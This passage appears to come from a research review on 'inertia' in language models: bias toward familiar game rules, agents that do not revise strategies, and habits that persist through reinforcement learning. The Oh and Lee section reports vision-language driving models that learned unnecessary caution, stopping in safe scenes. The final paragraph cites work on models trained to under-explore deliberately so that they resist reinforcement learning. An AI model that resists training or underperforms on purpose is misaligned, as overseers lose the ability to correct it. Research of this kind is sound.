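They reduced the problem by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on about 600 paired examples. Each pair showed the same map under contradictory rules, so the model couldn't predict the right output from the map alone. The model wrote a program describing the current rules, and a separate search program used it to choose the moves.

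The search program accounts for some of the improvement over choosing moves directly. Comparing the two kinds of fine-tuning is more informative because both used the search program. Fine-tuning on paired examples raised success over the other kind by 15.6 points on levels with contradictory rules, but by only 4.4 points on levels with familiar ones. Training had therefore weakened the habit of assuming the usual rules, at least within this game.

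Xu and colleagues also argue that larger models can be more biased towards familiar rules. Llama-3-70B gave the familiar next move a probability 18 percentage points higher than the move that followed the stated rules, a larger gap than in the 8-billion-parameter version. But larger models don't consistently do worse at the game. When prompted to reason step by step, Qwen2.5-72B solved 20% of the levels with contradictory rules, compared with 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

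Agents that use computers have similar difficulties. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, changed the tools, resources or constraints in text-command tasks while keeping the goal the same. The agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and revise their strategy.

These failures occur while a model is in use, with its weights fixed, so they don't measure resistance to training. *Experience Rot* (2026) lists several other tendencies that researchers have called inertia, such as a model imitating its own earlier responses in a conversation. It also cites a 2026 finding that agents rarely act on useful information they encounter during a task. When the researchers put the same information in the task prompt, the success rate rose from 56% to 76%, without any further training.

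### A recent habit that survived reinforcement learning

Habits learned after pre-training can also persist. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, on videos of road accidents. The models learned to choose whether to stop, slow down or maintain speed. Some also learned to write counterfactual reasoning about how the accident might have been avoided before choosing.

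The counterfactual reasoning made the models more cautious. Oh and Lee then trained them further with GRPO or a variant called GDPO. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop or slow down in ordinary driving videos with no accident.

| Stage of training | Without counterfactual reasoning | With counterfactual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 69.0% |
| After GRPO | 21.6% | 67.0% |
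| After GDPO | 12.4% | 61.0% |

Reinforcement learning slightly reduced unnecessary caution in both kinds of model, but the gap between them grew from 44 points to 45 after GRPO and 49 after GDPO. Oh and Lee conclude that the bias is a lasting change rather than a temporary effect of fine-tuning.

The experiment's design favoured that result, though. The reinforcement learning penalised KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, which discouraged the models from losing the bias. A stronger test would drop the penalty and explicitly reduce the reward for stopping when there is no danger. If the bias still persisted, the KL penalty couldn't be the reason.

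Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models deliberately trained to under-explore can resist reinforcement learning, so such resistance isn't always due to inertia.
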